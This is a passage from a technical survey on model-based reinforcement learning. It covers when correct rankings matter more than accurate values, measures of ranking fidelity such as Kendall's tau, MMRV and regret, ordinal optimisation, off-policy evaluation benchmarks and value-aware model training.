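The effect of a change in the scores also depends on how the agent uses them. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action, the argmax, uses only the order of the scores, as does best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ candidates and keeps the top one. The cross-entropy method usually gives equal weight to every plan in its elite group, such as the top 30 of 300, so errors matter only if they move a plan into or out of the group. Such errors can be common. In experiments with LeWorldModel, the top 30 plans by predicted endpoint and the top 30 by real endpoint shared 2.6 to 4.1 plans on average, when chance would give 3.

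Some planners never compute a numerical score. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) uses a video model to predict the results of a robot's candidate movements and a vision-language model to rank those results. An earlier stage corrects large mistakes using a single predicted attempt. Adding the ranking of nearby candidates raised success by 13 to 16 percentage points across three groups of simulated tasks. The paper divides the regret of a single choice into the coarseness of the search, the world model's errors, the ranking errors and any error remaining in the initial proposal. More candidates reduce only the coarseness. In a three-dimensional search, halving that term takes eight times as many candidates, and the world model may still mispredict the results of all of them.

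Other procedures use the size of the scores as well. Softmax weighting gives option $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\hat{Q}_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\hat{Q}_j/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the best option dominates. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a common alternative to the cross-entropy method, averages its sampled plans with weights of this kind. Applied to the earlier three-action example with $\tau = 1$, the true values give the best action 73% of the weight. Model B gives it 95%, because it exaggerates the differences. Model A gives it 45% and the second-best action 55%. An agent that picks actions with these probabilities loses 0.55 on average under model A, whereas one that always takes the top score loses 1. Softmax weighting therefore softens the effect of a reversed near tie, but a correct order alone does not determine the weights.

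Policy gradients, which improve a policy by many small adjustments, also depend on the sizes of the scores. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per action, the gradient for action $a$ is $\pi(a)\big(\hat{Q}(a) - \hat{V}\big)$, where $\hat{V}$ is the policy's average score. Suppose the policy starts by choosing equally among actions worth 10, 9 and 2. The average is 7, so the update makes the first two actions more likely. A model that scores them 10, 3 and 2 has the right order but an average of 5, so the update makes the second action less likely. The spread of the scores also affects how fast the policy learns, which matters for reward models.

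| Procedure | Add a constant to every score | Double every score | Distort scores but keep their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax, best-of-$n$ | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| Elite selection | Same elites | Same elites | Same elites |
| Softmax weighting | Same weights | More weight on the top option | Different weights |
| Policy gradient | Same average update | Update twice as large | Direction may change |

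Zhu and colleagues derive a margin condition for gradients, which guarantees that the model's gradient points uphill in the real environment if the gradient's error is smaller than its length. A model can predict a policy's value correctly and still get the gradient wrong. For example, if a policy chooses equally between two actions and the model swaps their success probabilities of 1 and 0, the model correctly predicts the policy's value of one half, but its gradient points in the opposite direction to the true gradient.

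### Why poor value estimates can still give good policies

The margin condition explains why agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far from correct. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the action gap $g(s)$, the difference in true value between the two actions available in state $s$. On a chain of 500 states with $\gamma = 0.95$, the largest error in the estimated values fell in proportion to $\gamma^k$ after $k$ updates, while the loss in performance fell roughly as $\gamma^{1.85k}$. At these rates, by the time the error had fallen to 8% of its starting level, the performance loss would have fallen below 1% of its starting level.

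Farahmand's theorem assumes that small gaps are rare:

$$\Pr\big(0 < g(s) \le t\big) \le c_g\, t^{\zeta}$$

A larger $\zeta$ means fewer near ties. If no value estimate is off by more than $e$, the agent can choose wrongly only in states where the gap is at most $2e$. The probability of such a state is at most $c_g(2e)^\zeta$, and a wrong choice there costs at most $2e$. Multiplying the two gives the bound on the policy's expected loss:

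$$\mathrm{Loss} \le C\, c_g\, (2e)^{1+\zeta}$$

The factor $C$ grows if the learned policy reaches states that the optimal policy rarely does, and the bound guarantees nothing if $C$ is infinite. Cutting the error to a tenth cuts the bound to a tenth without any assumption about gaps ($\zeta = 0$), and to a hundredth with $\zeta = 1$.

The full benefit requires a limit on the largest error. With root-mean-square error and $\zeta = 1$, the exponent falls from 2 to 4/3. With average absolute error, it is 1 for every $\zeta$, so the advantage disappears. The average error can be low even when a few states have large errors, which may reverse the order of options there even if the gap between them is wide.

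Farahmand's proof covers only two actions. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) extends the approach to any finite number of actions, for agents that combine a predictive model with a learned value function. A one-step example shows that the new exponent cannot be improved. Another shows that a persistent error in the scores can stop the policy's loss from reaching zero.

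*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a wrong choice between two actions loses more value when the gap between their true values is large, but is also less likely. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes that noise does real harm only when the gap is about the same size as the noise. For example, suppose the estimated difference between two actions has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The expected loss is greatest, about 0.17, when the true gap is 0.75. It is below 0.05 when the gap is 0.1, and about 0.004 when the gap is 3.

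Some algorithms deliberately widen the gap, which makes their values less accurate. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) modifies the Bellman update to increase the optimal action's lead over the others while keeping it optimal, and reports significantly better performance. One such method, advantage learning, lowers each action's value according to how far it already falls short of the best. This also reinforces early mistakes. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) shows that advantage learning has a larger bound on its loss than the ordinary update unless the agent's preferred actions are optimal throughout training. The paper's clipped version limits the adjustment. In a small test, it produced an average gap of 15.71, compared with 1.65 for the ordinary update. It found the right policy faster than unclipped advantage learning but more slowly than the ordinary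 update.

### Acting on the model only when the advantage exceeds the error

Zhu and colleagues turn the margin condition into a rule for when an agent should trust its model. The agent has a reference action or policy that it would otherwise use, and the model proposes an alternative. The agent accepts the proposal only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0$$

where $S$ is the estimated advantage over the reference, $B$ is a bound on the model's error in that comparison, and $\xi$ allows for the limited number of imagined outcomes behind the estimate. If $S$ exceeds $\xi$ but not the two error terms together, the proposal looks promising and the agent collects more evidence about the model. If $S$ does not even exceed $\xi$, the agent sets the proposal aside.

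One way to obtain $B$ is to compare predicted and real advantages on a set of calibration cases, then choose a bound large enough to cover the error in most of them. If new cases resemble the calibration cases, this limits the probability that the agent receives a bad proposal and accepts it. That probability is measured over all proposals, so if the limit is 5% and the agent accepts only 10% of proposals, up to half of the accepted ones could be bad.

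More records of the agent's usual behaviour may not tighten $B$, because they contain nothing about actions that it never tries. Zhu and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from such records whether a failure came from the model or from the planner. Targeted trials can provide the missing information, but the number required grows with the inverse square of the margin, so confirming an advantage half as large takes about four times as many. Near ties therefore take the most trials to settle, although choosing the wrong option in a near tie also does the least harm.

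They tested the rule in small artificial environments with 16 states and four actions, where they could compute the true returns. Across 11,520 proposals, accepting every positive predicted advantage led to harmful choices in 5.10% of cases, and the rule reduced this to 0.30%. When evidence was scarce, the strictest form of the rule sometimes accepted nothing.

The second test involved language models that call software tools. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B, wrote a function call. A language world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, then proposed a revision and predicted its consequences. The researchers used 20% of the requests for calibration and the rest for testing. They report these average success rates over three benchmarks:

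| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always revise | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Best rival rule (consistency of the predictions) | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Revise if $S > 0$ | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Revise if $S - B - \xi > 0$ | 91.6% | 92.0% |

On these figures, a rule that uses only the predicted advantage already beats the best rival, and including the error terms adds another 6 to 7 points.

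The reported figures are inconsistent, however. According to the paper, every rule chose between the same original call and the same revision. On the BFCL v4 benchmark with Llama, the revision was correct for 22.5% of requests, and the full rule accepted 55.6% of revisions. Even if the rule accepted every correct revision and every original call it kept was correct, it would succeed on only 66.9% of requests, but the paper reports 78.1%. On API-Bank, a rule based on the model's confidence accepted 99.6% of revisions, so its success rate should be within half a percentage point of the rate for always revising, but the paper reports 88.6% for the rule and 66.7% for always revising. Either the rules did not all receive the same revisions or the tables describe different runs. Until Zhu and colleagues explain the discrepancies, the experiments in small environments are the better evidence for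 the rule.

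## Measures of how well a model preserves an ordering

An agent that takes only the top-scoring option needs less of the ranking to be correct than one that keeps an elite group or weights every option by its score. No single measure therefore describes how well a model orders options for every use, and two models that score the same on one common measure can differ sevenfold on another.

### Pairs, top choices and the size of mistakes

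Kendall's tau counts pairs. Take $n$ options and compare every pair. If the model puts $C$ pairs in their true order and reverses $D$ of them, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Like Spearman's coefficient, tau runs from $-1$ to $+1$. Pairwise accuracy is $C$ divided by the number of pairs, so without ties, tau and pairwise accuracy can be calculated from each other. For example, an accuracy of 90% corresponds to a tau of 0.8. Both measures count every reversed pair equally, whether the two options are nearly tied or far apart in value, and whether they are at the top or the bottom of the list. Spearman's coefficient gives more weight to an option that moves many places, but it doesn't use the options' values either.

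Other measures depend only on the top of the ranking. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ truly best options that the model also ranks in its top $k$. It doesn't reflect the order within the top $k$ or how bad the wrongly included options are. Selected-action agreement is the share of states in which the action the model ranks first is truly the best one. It counts all disagreements equally, so a model with higher agreement can lose more on average. For example, a model that picks the second-best action in 30% of states and loses 0.01 each time has 70% agreement and an average loss of 0.003, while a model that errs in 1% of states and loses 5 each time has 99% agreement and an average loss of 0.05.

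Regret at $k$ measures the loss directly. It assumes that someone will test the model's top $k$ options for real and keep the best of them:

$$\mathrm{Regret@}k = \max_{i} V_i - \max_{j \in \text{top } k} V_j$$

With $k = 1$ this is ordinary regret. It can be zero for a model that orders everything below the top at random.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, wanted a measure that covers the whole list and also reflects the size of each mistake. They proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For $N$ policies with real performance $R_i$ and simulated performance $\hat{R}_i$,

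$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(\hat{R}_i < \hat{R}_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy therefore contributes the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy the simulator misorders it with, and a perfect ranking scores 0. Because only each policy's worst violation counts, MMRV doesn't show how many others there were. Robotics papers now often report MMRV beside Pearson's correlation. For example, *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an MMRV of 0.018 and a correlation of 0.911.

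### Four policies and two simulators

Suppose four policies have true success rates of 0.80, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.10. Simulator P swaps the first two in its ranking, and simulator Q swaps the middle two.

| | Simulator P | Simulator Q |
|---|---|---|
| True rates, in the simulator's order | 0.75, 0.80, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.75, 0.10 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.67 |
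| Pairwise accuracy | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best policy ranked first | No | Yes |
| Regret at 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Regret at 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MMRV | 0.025 | 0.175 |

Each simulator reverses one pair out of six, so the measures based on ranks or pairs give both the same score. MMRV gives them different scores because it accounts for the gap between the misordered policies. P misorders two policies that are 0.05 apart, and each contributes 0.05 to the sum, so its MMRV is $0.10/4 = 0.025$. Q misorders two that are 0.35 apart, so its MMRV is $0.70/4 = 0.175$.

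P is the better simulator by MMRV, but an engineer who deploys the top-ranked policy loses 0.05 in success rate with P and nothing with Q. An engineer who keeps the top two for further training should prefer P, because Q would discard the policy that succeeds 75% of the time and keep one that succeeds 40% of the time. P is also safer if the best policy might turn out to be too slow or too expensive to use, because Q's next choice would have a success rate 0.35 below that of the best remaining policy.

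*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) proves that if the simulator has a single top policy, the regret is at most $N/2$ times the MMRV. If that policy is the wrong one, both it and the best policy have a violation at least as large as the regret. Together they add at least twice the regret to the sum of violations, which is $N$ times the MMRV. The bound is 0.05 for P, which equals the loss, and 0.35 for Q, which equals the loss only if the best policy is unavailable. Viola also proves that the largest regret over all subsets of the candidates equals the largest real gap between two misordered policies.

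### How much regret a good score still allows

Viola asks how much regret each measure allows in the worst case. In this analysis, someone runs $K$ policies on a set of tasks, once for real and once in a simulator or other evaluator, and then uses the evaluator to choose a policy for each task. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1. With five policies, an average regret of at most 0.05 is certain only if the measure reaches these values:

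| Measure | Value needed |
|---|---|
| MMRV, with a single top policy on each task | at most 0.02 |
| Pairwise accuracy within tasks | at least 0.995 |
| Pearson correlation over all tasks and policies | at least 0.99949 |
| Kendall's tau over all tasks and policies | at least 0.9998 |
| Spearman correlation over all tasks and policies | at least 0.999996 |

More policies make the guarantees weaker. A Pearson correlation of 0.9 rules out nothing once there are fifteen policies.

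Few real evaluators are close to this bad, because the worst case puts all the error on the choices where it does the most harm. When Viola added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 to real tables of results, the guarantee from the correlation was about 180 times the actual regret. The guarantee from MMRV was also pessimistic, at 6.5 times the actual regret, but still useful.

A more practical way to test a measure is to check whether it gives better scores to evaluators that cause less regret. Viola did this on 32 tables of machine-translation results, each comparing many automatic metrics. The median Kendall's tau between the measure and low regret was 0.32 for Pearson's correlation, 0.52 for MMRV and 0.56 for pairwise accuracy. On a benchmark of 15,625 neural network designs, MMRV had almost no relationship with low regret ($-0.04$), and Pearson's correlation did only slightly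 better than on translation (0.35). On that benchmark, the share of true top designs among an evaluator's top 100 was a good predictor of the regret from testing a shortlist (0.79). A measure that resembles the decision seems to be a better guide than a generally good one.

### What a measurement has to state

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* argues that a model's fidelity is defined only relative to a stated use and set of policies and outcomes. Every number in the tables above is likewise specific to the use, policies and outcomes for which it was measured.

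A model's tau depends on which options are compared, because some pairs are harder to order than others. In Ariq and Ahmad's experiment with 45 policies, the model of the walker misordered 4.4% of pairs from the same training run but 19.1% of pairs in which the two policies had different random seeds. If the options are all possible policies, nobody can count the pairs, so researchers use distances between reward functions instead.

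The distribution of states or tasks and the way the results are combined matter just as much. Suppose two policies succeed at rates of 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy task and 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one. A model predicts 0.8 and 0.9 on the easy task and 0.1 and 0.2 on the hard one. It ranks the policies in the wrong order on both tasks, yet the Pearson correlation over the four pairs of actual and predicted rates is 0.96, because the model correctly predicts higher success rates on the easy task. Computing the measure within each task and then averaging removes this effect.

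However, ranking measures computed within each task and then averaged are a poor guide if the engineer must choose one policy for all tasks. Suppose policy A succeeds at rates of 0.9 and 0.5 on two tasks, and policy B at 0.3 and 0.6. A is better on average, by 0.70 to 0.45. A model predicts 0.6 and 0.2 for A, and 0.5 and 0.8 for B. It orders the policies correctly on both tasks, so its tau is 1 and its MMRV is 0, but its predicted averages are 0.40 for A and 0.65 for B. The engineer therefore deploys B and loses 0.25 in average success rate. Viola proves that no measure based only on the order within tasks can rule out this mistake in general, and recommends also publishing each policy's real and predicted averages.

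The true values used to check a ranking are often estimates themselves. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports how often an estimator selects the best policy, separating datasets where the true values are known exactly from those where a randomised trial only estimates them. With 50 runs of each policy, the one that succeeds 80% of the time will do worse than the one that succeeds 75% of the time in about 24% of experiments, and the two will tie in another 8%. When the better policy does worse, a perfect simulator will appear to have made the same mistake as simulator P. Noise mostly reverses pairs whose values are close, which is one reason Li and colleagues weight violations by the real gap.

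These measures need a rule for ties. If a simulator gives all four policies in the earlier example the same score, the regret ranges from 0 to 0.70, depending on how the engineer breaks the tie. Li and colleagues' formula counts a tied pair as a violation only for the truly worse policy, which gives an MMRV of 0.29. Viola counts it only for the truly better policy, which gives 0.41.

### Widely spaced options and options found by search

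When options are widely spaced, a high score may come entirely from the easy comparisons. Suppose five policies succeed about 80% of the time and five about 20% of the time, with small differences inside each group. A model that ranks the better group above the worse one but orders the members of each group at random has an expected Spearman correlation of 0.76 and an expected pairwise accuracy of 78%. It cannot help choose among the five good policies, which is probably the only choice of practical interest.

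Pearson's correlation depends on the spread in the same way. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for a model's errors and 0.25 for the true success rates, the correlation is about 0.98. If the standard deviation of the true rates falls to 0.02 and the errors stay the same, the correlation drops to about 0.37. A pool that includes early training checkpoints often has a wide spread, while the finalists for deployment often have a narrow one. Reporting pairwise accuracy separately for large and small margins would reveal this dependence on spread.

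A good score, even on close options, applies only to the options tested. A larger pool is more likely to contain a policy that the model badly overrates. Ariq and Ahmad drew random pools from their 45 policies and took the policy the model ranked highest in each. For the walker, where tau over all 45 was 0.80, the average normalised regret rose from 0.047 with pools of eight to 0.083 with pools of 32. For the cheetah, where tau was 0.96, it fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001. A larger pool also usually contains a better best policy, and the cheetah model was accurate enough to find it.

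They then took ten policies for each body and trained them for 500 more steps inside the frozen model. Real returns fell by an average of 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker, while predicted returns fell by only 5 and 17. One cheetah policy's real return dropped from 329 to 150 while its predicted return rose from 372 to 373. This wasn't the usual form of model exploitation, since predicted returns fell on average. But although the model had ranked the original policies well, its predictions missed much of the decline in real returns.

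Testing a few policies guarantees little about a new one. Viola proved that a 95% bound on regret that is always informative requires at least 19 tested policies, even if the new policy is drawn at random from the same source as the tested ones. A policy trained against the model does not come from that source, so the result doesn't cover it. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* therefore lists exploitability as a quantity to report separately from the agreement between rankings.

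### Why an order takes fewer samples than a value

The true order has to be established, but this can take much less work than measuring each option's value. The field of ordinal optimisation grew from this idea. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, trace it to Ho and colleagues, who observed in 1992 that simulations reveal the order of several designs sooner than their average performance. Dai explained this in *Convergence Properties of Ordinal Comparison* (1996) by proving that, with $n$ samples of each option, the probability of selecting the wrong option shrinks exponentially, while the error in an estimated average shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

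For two options with normally distributed samples, Dai gives the probability of the correct order exactly:

$$\Pr(\text{correct order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\Delta}{d}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true margin, $d$ is the standard deviation of the difference between one sample of each option, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The formula also works approximately for success rates. About 10 trials of each policy give a 95% chance of ranking the one that succeeds 75% of the time above the one that succeeds 40% of the time. With 40 trials of each, the chance of error falls to roughly one in 3,000, while the uncertainty in each success rate only halves. Measuring the 75% rate to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 290 trials.

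The saving in trials disappears when the options are close. Telling 80% from 75% with the same 95% chance of being right takes about 380 trials of each policy, more than measuring one of them to within five points takes. Ranking needs fewer trials than direct measurement only when the margin is wide compared with the precision that the measurement would need.

Exponential convergence also requires that the options not be exactly tied and that extreme outcomes be rare enough. If one knows only that the variance of each estimate shrinks like $1/n$, Dai's bound on the probability of error also shrinks only like $1/n$. More data can even make a correct ordering less likely at first. Suppose each sample is the option's true value plus or minus 1, with equal probability, and the true values are 0.8 and 0. One sample of each option gives the correct order 75% of the time, but two samples of each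 give it only 69% of the time.

Knowing that the error shrinks exponentially isn't enough to decide when to stop sampling. Glynn and Juneja prove that if outcomes have no upper limit and nothing more is known about their distribution, a procedure that guarantees a small probability of error needs an infinite number of samples on average. A finite average number is enough if there are known limits on the outcomes, or on how extreme they can be on average. Success rates and most rewards in reinforcement learning have such limits.

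The most important condition for learned models is that the estimates converge to the true values. A biased model violates this condition. Running more imagined episodes quickly shows how the model ranks the policies, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking. Fast convergence to the true ranking applies to trials in the real environment, or to the random part of a model's error.

A second idea from ordinal optimisation is to accept any good option rather than only the best. The textbook chapter *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* illustrates this with 200 designs whose true costs are 1 to 200. It adds an independent random error between 0 and 100 to each cost and selects the 12 designs with the lowest observed costs. On average, about five of these are truly among the best 12, compared with 0.7 if the selection were random. The selection includes the single best design only about half the time,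 but it almost always includes at least one of the best 12. This supports using a crude model to choose a shortlist and then testing the shortlisted options in reality. But the argument depends on the errors being independent, and a learned model may overrate a whole family of similar policies together.

### Ranking in off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation uses records of how other policies behaved to estimate how much reward a policy would collect. Its benchmarks adopted ranking measures early, because the estimates are often used only to choose between candidate policies. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the three measures in a benchmark called DOPE. Rank correlation and regret at $k$ measure how well an estimator selects policies. Absolute error measures how far its estimates are from the true values, which matters when someone has to decide whether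 even the best candidate is good enough to justify the cost and danger of deployment.

Definitions vary between papers. *HOPE* (2023) computes Spearman's coefficient on ranks, while the formula for "rank correlation" in *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) correlates the values themselves, which is Pearson's coefficient. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) uses regret at 3 and divides it by the gap between the best and worst candidates. This makes tasks comparable, but a very poor candidate widens the gap and so lowers the estimator's normalised regret. In the four-policy example, removing the policy that succeeds 10% of the time raises simulator P's normalised regret at 1 from 0.07 to 0.125. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) points out that safety-critical applications may need measures based on a policy's worst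 outcomes instead of its average.

How well the estimators rank policies depends on how the policies were trained. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found rank correlations above 0.9 on most tasks for two training methods that keep a policy close to the recorded behaviour. For D4PG, a method without this constraint, the correlation was quite low on the hardest group of tasks, which involved simulated walking and running. Across the whole benchmark, though, the regret from choosing among D4PG's policies was often low.

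Low regret may also reflect an easy choice. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark built on debt collection, the same candidate policy was best in all 190 runs, so always picking it, without looking at any data, would have given zero regret. Viola recalls a similar case from 1884, when John Finley's tornado forecasts were 96.6% correct but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct.

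Ariq and Ahmad compared their world models with fitted Q evaluation, a standard off-policy estimator that learns values directly from the records. Its normalised regret was 0.189 for the cheetah and 0.131 for the walker, against 0.0004 and 0.069 for the world models. They also tested real trials alone, using successive halving, which repeatedly drops the worse half of the candidates. For the walker, 16 real episodes cut the regret to 0.036, about half that of the world model. For the cheetah, the regret was still 0.0014 after 64 real episodes, higher than the world model's regret with none. Proving that a choice was right was much harder than making a good one. Using 64 real episodes to correct the models' predictions, they could statistically certify 13% of the choices for the cheetah and none for the walker.

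### WorldModelGym

Reka's *WorldModelGym* (2026), a benchmark from an AI company, applies regret to a choice among action sequences. It covers more than 100 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. For each question, the world model receives a short history of observations and a menu of five action sequences, four that look alike and one random. It predicts the total reward of each, and a fixed rule picks the highest. Reka has already run all five in the real environment, so the score needs no further trials:

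$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{\text{best return} - \text{return of the chosen sequence}}{\text{best return} - \text{return of the random sequence}}$$

In one example, a robot arm has to reach and press a button. The best sequence earns 620. Three similar sequences get near the button but barely press it, and earn 272, 265 and 211. The random sequence earns 33. A model that picks the second-best sequence has a regret of $(620 - 272)/(620 - 33) = 0.59$.

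A score of 1, which Reka describes as no better than random, is the score for picking the random sequence. Choosing blindly from this whole menu would score 0.58 on average, and choosing blindly among the other four sequences would score 0.47. A score of 0.5 on such a menu is therefore weak evidence of skill, and the right baseline depends on the menu.

The benchmark also reports how far the predicted rewards are from the real ones, to separate models that choose well because they predict well from those that choose well by luck. One correct choice can be luck, but luck should average out over many questions. A model that keeps choosing correctly with inaccurate rewards may instead have errors that preserve the order.

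Every sequence is fixed in advance, so the benchmark does not test how a model performs when an agent keeps reacting to what it observes. An earlier version of Reka's benchmark tested this by having a trained policy act in the real environment while seeing only the frames that the world model predicted. The score was the share of its normal return that the policy kept. That test could include video models that predict no rewards, but it ran one policy at a time and did not require a model to compare alternatives.

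## Training a model to predict values instead of states

Regret and rank correlation evaluate a model after training, while value-aware model learning changes the training itself. It fits a dynamics model so that the values computed from its predictions are right, even if the predicted states are wrong.

### How a wrong model changes a Bellman update

Suppose an agent knows the reward function and has some value estimate $V$. With the true transition probabilities $P$, a Bellman update gives an action the value $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[V(s')]$. With a learned model $\hat{P}$, the agent averages over the model's next states instead. The rewards cancel, so the size of the error in the update is

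$$\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\big)\,V(s')\Big|$$

For each state and action, only the expected value of the next state matters. The model can put probability on the wrong states as long as this average is right.

Likelihood training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which limits the error only indirectly. Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), gives the link as two inequalities:

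$$\Big|\sum_{s'} (P - \hat{P})\,V\Big| \;\le\; \|P - \hat{P}\|_1 \max|V| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat{P})}\;\max|V|$$

where $\|P - \hat{P}\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences in probability. A model with a tiny divergence therefore gives almost correct updates, but a model with a large divergence may do so too. For example, suppose an action leads to one of two states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, both states are worth 6, and the model swaps the probabilities. The update is exactly right, but the bound allows an error of 11.25 before discounting. Like the earlier bound for whole policies, this one counts all misplaced probability as harmful. But it uses the size of the values instead of their span, so adding 1,000 to every value would loosen the bound without changing the error.

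### A wrong prediction with zero loss

Suppose an action moves a cart to position 10 with probability 0.7 and to position 0 with probability 0.3. The agent's value estimate will change as it learns:

| Position | 0 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current value estimate | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Later value estimate | 0 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

Under the current estimate, the expected value of the next state is 7. Suppose the model can predict only a single position. Training on squared error leads it to predict the average position, 7, which has a value of only 4. A model that always predicts position 9 has zero value-aware loss, because the value of that position is exactly 7. But the cart never stops at position 9, so this model's likelihood is zero, the worst possible.

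Ignoring rewards and discounting, suppose the agent could instead take an action that is certain to lead to a state worth 5. With the squared-error model, the agent wrongly takes this action because 5 is more than 4, while with the value-aware model it correctly moves the cart.

### The worst case over a class of value functions

The agent doesn't know the right value function when it fits the model. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore guard against every function in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$:

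$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{P}) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mu}\left[\,\sup_{V \in \mathcal{F}} \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{P}}[V(s')]\,\Big|^2\,\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of states and actions in the data, and the supremum picks the value function for which the model's error is largest. In practice, one observed next state replaces the true distribution $P$.

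The class $\mathcal{F}$ determines how strict the loss is. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only constant functions, every model has zero loss. If it contains every function between $-1$ and 1, the worst-case error is $\|P - \hat{P}\|_1$, and the loss again treats all states alike. A useful class lies between these extremes, such as the functions that are linear in some features of the state, with a limit on the length of the weight vector. The worst-case error is then easy to compute because it is proportional to the distance between the true and predicted average features.

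Another choice is the class of functions whose slope is at most 1. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the worst-case error is then the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this connects value-aware learning to optimal transport theory. Wei and colleagues add that models trained this way tend to be smooth, which makes them less prone to compounding errors and exploitation.

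Training a model to limit its worst-case error over a whole class of value functions can make it worse for the one the agent uses. In the cart example, the current estimate never rises by more than 3 per unit of distance, so the class can be all functions with slopes up to 3. The worst-case error of a single predicted position is three times its average distance from where the cart stops, which gives 12.6 for position 7, 10.2 for position 9 and 9 for position 10. Position 10 has the lowest worst-case error, but the current estimate values it at 10 when the correct value is 7.

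Wei and colleagues report that, in a small problem with a deliberately coarse model, the worst-case loss led to more accurate values and higher returns than likelihood did. With neural networks, however, finding the worst value function is itself a hard optimisation problem.

### Fitting the model to the current value estimate

Farahmand's iterative version avoids the search for a worst case. An agent that computes values by repeated Bellman updates starts with $V_0$, uses it to compute $V_1$, and so on. To get from $V_k$ to $V_{k+1}$, it needs the model to be right only about the expected value of $V_k$. So each round fits a new model to the latest estimate:

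$$\hat{P}_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\hat{P}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big|\,V_k(s'_i) - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{P}(\cdot \mid s_i,a_i)}[V_k(s')]\,\Big|^2$$

The agent then uses this model for one Bellman update, fits a new value function to the results, collects more data and repeats. This method is called IterVAML.

Farahmand proves that, under some technical conditions, the fitted model's value error approaches the lowest possible for the chosen type of model as the amount of data grows. Likelihood training has no such guarantee. In the cart example, more data would only bring the squared-error model's prediction closer to position 7.

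A second theorem limits how much return the final policy loses compared with the optimal policy. After $K$ rounds, the average loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\,C \max_{k}\big(\varepsilon_k + \gamma e_k\big) + 2\gamma^K R_{\max}\Big]$$

where $e_k$ is the model's root-mean-square value error in round $k$, $\varepsilon_k$ is the error in fitting the value function, and $C$, which is at least 1, grows if policies can reach states that are rare in the data. Unlike the simulation lemma, this bound ignores model errors that don't affect values. But its constant is also enormous. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front is 19,800, so guaranteeing a loss of less than one point of return requires errors below about 0.00005. The paper proves these bounds but includes no experiments.

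### Why the value-aware loss can fail in practice

The loss is only as informative as the value estimate it uses. Before an agent has found any reward, that estimate may be almost constant, so nearly every model has a loss close to zero, which gives little signal for training.

A model can also become wrong when the value estimate changes. Under the later estimate in the cart example, the expected value is still 7, but the model that predicts position 9 now gives a value of 9. An agent choosing between moving the cart and a guaranteed value of 8 would wrongly move it. The squared-error model, which was wrong under the earlier estimate, now gives exactly 7. Refitting the model in every round should correct this, but with neural networks the refitting can fail.

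Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace the failure to two causes. The first is that the loss depends on the value estimate at the predicted state, which may lie far from any state in the data. The estimate there is meaningless, but it may happen to equal the value of the real next state, giving a low loss. The second is that the loss can have many local minima. For a model that predicts a single state $\hat{s}$ when the real one is $s'$, its gradient with respect to the prediction is

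$$2\big(V(\hat{s}) - V(s')\big)\,\nabla V(\hat{s})$$

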